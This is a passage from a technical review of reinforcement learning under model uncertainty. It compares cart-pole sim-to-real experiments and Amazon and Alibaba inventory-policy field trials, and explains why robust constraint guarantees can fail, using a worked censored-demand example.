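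Muratore and colleagues blame part of the remaining gap on the cart's pinion, a toothed plastic wheel that had worn badly. In simulation, all the policies tolerated changes in the pinion's radius. The wear therefore probably contributed to the gap through an effect the simulator left out, such as slack between the teeth.

Xu and Tran's balancing policy, by contrast, transferred after training on a single model. Better system identification may explain this, but the starting states also differed. Xu and Tran started with a slow cart and a nearly upright pole, while Muratore and colleagues' policy took over from a swing-up whose final state varied from trial to trial. Running both training methods on the same cart from the same starting states would show whether careful modelling can replace randomisation.

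Xu and Tran compared several kinds of training for swing-up on one cart. They varied the constants within a range that widened during training, and tested the policies in simulation before trying them on the physical cart.

| Constants varied in training | Simulated success, severe disturbance | Physical cart |
|---|---|---|
| None (two runs) | 83% and 82% | failed |
| Three motor constants, by up to 5% | 100% | succeeded |
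| The same three and hinge friction, by up to 10% | 88% | failed |
| All constants, by up to 10% | 88% | failed |

One policy, trained while every physical constant was varied, kept the pole swinging for 200 seconds without getting it upright. This failure was hard to predict from the simulated test, which mainly added noise to the readings and the voltage. According to the paper's table, the test changed the physical constants by at most 0.1%.

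Average reward was an even worse guide. The policy with the highest simulated reward, about −915, never raised the pole. A policy loses 10 points for each step the pole hangs down, so this one's episodes probably ended within 100 steps, perhaps because the cart ran off the track, which would have stopped the losses. The policy that worked on the real cart scored −1,371 without disturbances, slightly below four others that failed. Xu and Tran caution that their hardware tests were limited, and one successful policy can't establish that 5% is the right range.

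Their other remedy, the voltage filter, acts every 0.01 seconds and moves the voltage only a thirtieth of the way towards the value the policy requests. The voltage can therefore change by at most 0.67 volts per step, compared with about 8 volts per step under the policy that broke the wheel. The filter also slows the response. When the policy requests a full reversal, the voltage takes about 0.2 seconds to reach zero. Xu and Tran used the same filter in training, so the policy could learn to allow for the delay.

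Both hardware studies measured return or success and did not count constraint violations, so they can't show whether a violation rate measured in simulation, with or without a safety filter like Kushwaha and Biron's, holds on a real cart.

### Turning sales records into a simulator

Amazon's researchers train ordering policies by replaying records of what past customers bought, assuming that the retailer's orders don't affect demand or prices. *Deep Inventory Management* (Madeka, Torkkola and colleagues, 2022) reports training on 104 weeks of records for 80,000 products.

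Sales records understate demand whenever a product sells out, a problem known as censored demand. Amazon can estimate the missing sales from visits to the product's web page. Suppose 600 people see the page while the product is in stock and 30 of them buy it, and another 400 see it after it sells out. At the same rate, those 400 would have bought 20, so the estimated demand is 50 instead of 30. Alibaba makes a similar correction based on the time of day the product sold out.

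Madeka and colleagues prove that replay can estimate the value of any policy accurately if there are enough products. The error bound shrinks with the square root of the number of products, so quadrupling that number halves the bound. But the proof treats products as independent. A recession or a port strike affects thousands of them at once, so 80,000 sales histories then contain much less information than the formula implies.

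### Amazon's field trials

On 19 later weeks of records, Amazon's learned policy earned 79% as much as an oracle with access to future data. A base-stock rule earned 65%, and a version adjusted for delivery times earned 74%. Madeka and colleagues then ran a 26-week field trial that randomly assigned 10,000 products to the learned policy or to Amazon's existing system. The learned policy held about 12% less stock, give or take 6 points, and revenue did not change significantly.

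The replay had assumed that suppliers deliver every order in full, in one shipment. In practice, they may send part of an order, split it over several weeks or insist on a minimum quantity. Andaz, Eisenach and colleagues (2023), in *Learning an Inventory Control Policy with General Inventory Arrival Dynamics*, added a neural network that predicts how much of each order will arrive in each week. For example, if the retailer orders 100 items and the supplier has only 75, 45 might arrive in the first week and 30 in the next.

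They report two further randomised trials with policies trained on this simulator, along with their own analysis of the original trial. Each lasted several months and compared the learned policy with Amazon's base-stock system.

| Change relative to the existing system | Original simulator | New simulator, first trial | New simulator, second trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward (revenue minus purchase costs) | no clear change | +3.5% | +2.7% |
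| Stock held | −15.2% | +11.1% | +3.3% |
| Quantity ordered | +31.1% | −7.2% | no clear change |
| Sales | no clear change | +3.4% | +1.8% |

In Madeka and colleagues' replay, the original policy ordered less than the conventional rules, but in the field it ordered 31% more than the existing system. Although the baselines differed, this is consistent with the researchers' warning that errors in the simulator can undo an apparent advantage.

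In replay, the new policy had earned 18% more than a base-stock rule, at least five times its gain in either field trial. Part of the difference may be because Amazon's production system, the baseline in the trials, was probably better than the simple rule used in the replay. The replay also used the same delivery model as the training, which favoured the new policy. The field gains are still good evidence that a learned policy can beat a strong conventional system, though by a much smaller margin than the replay suggested.

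Andaz and colleagues also checked whether their delivery model stayed accurate when the learned policy placed the orders. The model had learned from the old system's orders, and a new policy may order in quantities that the old one rarely tried. In the second trial of the new simulator, they found almost no significant difference in forecast accuracy between products under the two systems.

### Alibaba's rollout

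By October 2025, Alibaba was using a single learned policy for all the stock it manages on its shopping site Tmall, more than a million combinations of product and warehouse. According to *DeepStock*, the company aims to retrain the policy about every six weeks on the latest 90 days of data to follow changes in demand. The policy sets its target stock level from recent sales and demand forecasts. In a test on later records, a version without this built-in structure raised the share of days out of stock by 10 percentage points and held each item about six days longer.

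A pilot in July 2024 covered 10% of Alibaba's imported products. Relative to the other 90%, the average time stock spent in the warehouse fell by 9.5 days, and the share of days ending without stock fell by 0.83%. But Alibaba had picked products with obvious inventory problems. Some of these would probably have improved anyway, and comparing them with products that had fewer problems doesn't correct for this.

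The larger rollout in April 2025 gives a more believable estimate. It covered all imported products and 87% of domestic ones, which left no proper control group, so Alibaba simulated what its old system would have done with the actual delivery times. Under the new policy, Alibaba held imported items one day less on average and domestic items two days less, with no noticeable difference in stock-outs. Assuming an average inventory of 5 billion yuan, the company estimates that it holds 350 million yuan less stock and saves 13.3 million yuan a year in the cost of capital.

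Alibaba trained the policy with fixed delivery times even though real ones vary. *DeepStock* argues that a simpler model improves training enough to outweigh the lost realism. Amazon's results suggest the opposite, since only the policies trained with the detailed delivery model clearly raised reward. The trials covered different periods and products, so we can't tell from them how much detail a simulator needs.

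Both companies trained for good average results on past data, without an uncertainty set or an adversary, so their success is evidence for learned ordering policies but not for worst-case training. They also faced conditions that Bossens's inventory task leaves out, including unreliable deliveries, unrecorded demand, demand that shifts over time and thousands of products. Even *gym-invmgmt*, which is much more realistic, has only one product and fixed delivery times.

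### What a budget met on average permits

Many products also have to share one warehouse. Eisenach and colleagues limited the expected amount of stock in each week, which is stricter than one budget for the whole period. A neural network forecasts a price for storage space, and the ordering policy buys less when the price is high. They tested this method on records for 250,000 products from May 2022 to May 2023, with 100 artificial histories of the storage limit.

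Starting from Amazon's actual stock, the learned policy exceeded the limit by more than 10% in 10.7% of weeks. A base-stock rule with conventional planning did so in 17.6% of weeks and earned slightly less. Eisenach and colleagues note that many of the artificial limits were tighter than a real company would tolerate before building more space. Still, stock can overflow this often when the constraint applies only to an average, because unused space in one week can't hold the excess from another.

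Robust constrained training usually promises even less, because its budget covers a whole episode. If the constraint-cost is never negative, Markov's inequality gives a limit on how bad individual episodes can be:

$$\Pr(\text{total constraint-cost}\ge k\,d)\le \frac1k.$$

Under Bossens's test budget of about 9.5 excess items, one episode in ten could still have 95. Even this weak bound does not hold for the cart-pole speed limit, because slow steps count as negative.

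Average performance is a better guide to what an operator will see when there are many independent runs. A retailer with a million product-warehouse pairs will usually see results close to the average, unless something affects many of them at once. The owner of a single cart has no other carts to offset a bad run, and that run could break the cart.

### The assumptions behind a robust guarantee

Let $P^*$ be the real system. A robust constraint protects it through two inequalities:

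$$C_{\pi,P^*}(s)\ \le\ \max_{P\in\mathcal P}C_{\pi,P}(s)\ \le\ d.$$

A robustness guarantee holds if the real system lies in the uncertainty set. Muratore and colleagues say that nobody can ensure this for a physical machine, and their estimate of lost performance depends on a similar assumption. A cart-pole with a delayed motor, for instance, lies outside a set that varies only the pole's mass.

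The right inequality holds if the finished policy stays within its budget under the true worst case. So training has to find that worst case, or a reliable upper bound on it, and the optimiser has to find a policy that meets the budget there. Neither is certain with neural networks. Bossens and Nitanda warn that their tests may miss the worst model, and even in those tests, none of their one-product policies met the constraint.

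Finally, the constraints have to cover whatever causes the harm. Xu and Tran's first swing-up policy stayed within the voltage limit but still broke the wheel, because no constraint limited how fast the voltage changed.

The guarantee can fail even when only the first assumption is wrong. Suppose a shop's daily demand is normal with a mean of 8 and a standard deviation of 3, and the shop has always started the day with 8 items. It sells out on half of all days and records average sales of 6.8. If the owner treats sales as demand, 100 days of records give a 95% confidence interval for mean demand of about 6.5 to 7.1, which excludes the true mean of 8.

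The owner now wants to miss at most 0.1 sales per day, on average, for every mean in that interval. The recorded sales have a standard deviation of only 1.75, so the calculation gives a stock level of about 9.2. The calculation finds the exact worst case, meets the limit and restricts the harm the owner cares about, but in the real shop the policy misses about 0.68 sales per day, nearly seven times the limit.

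Collecting more of the same records makes this worse. After 10,000 days, the interval narrows to 6.77 to 6.84, the recommended level falls to 8.9, and the shop misses about 0.8 sales per day. The owner would have to record or estimate how many customers left empty-handed, as Amazon and Alibaba do.
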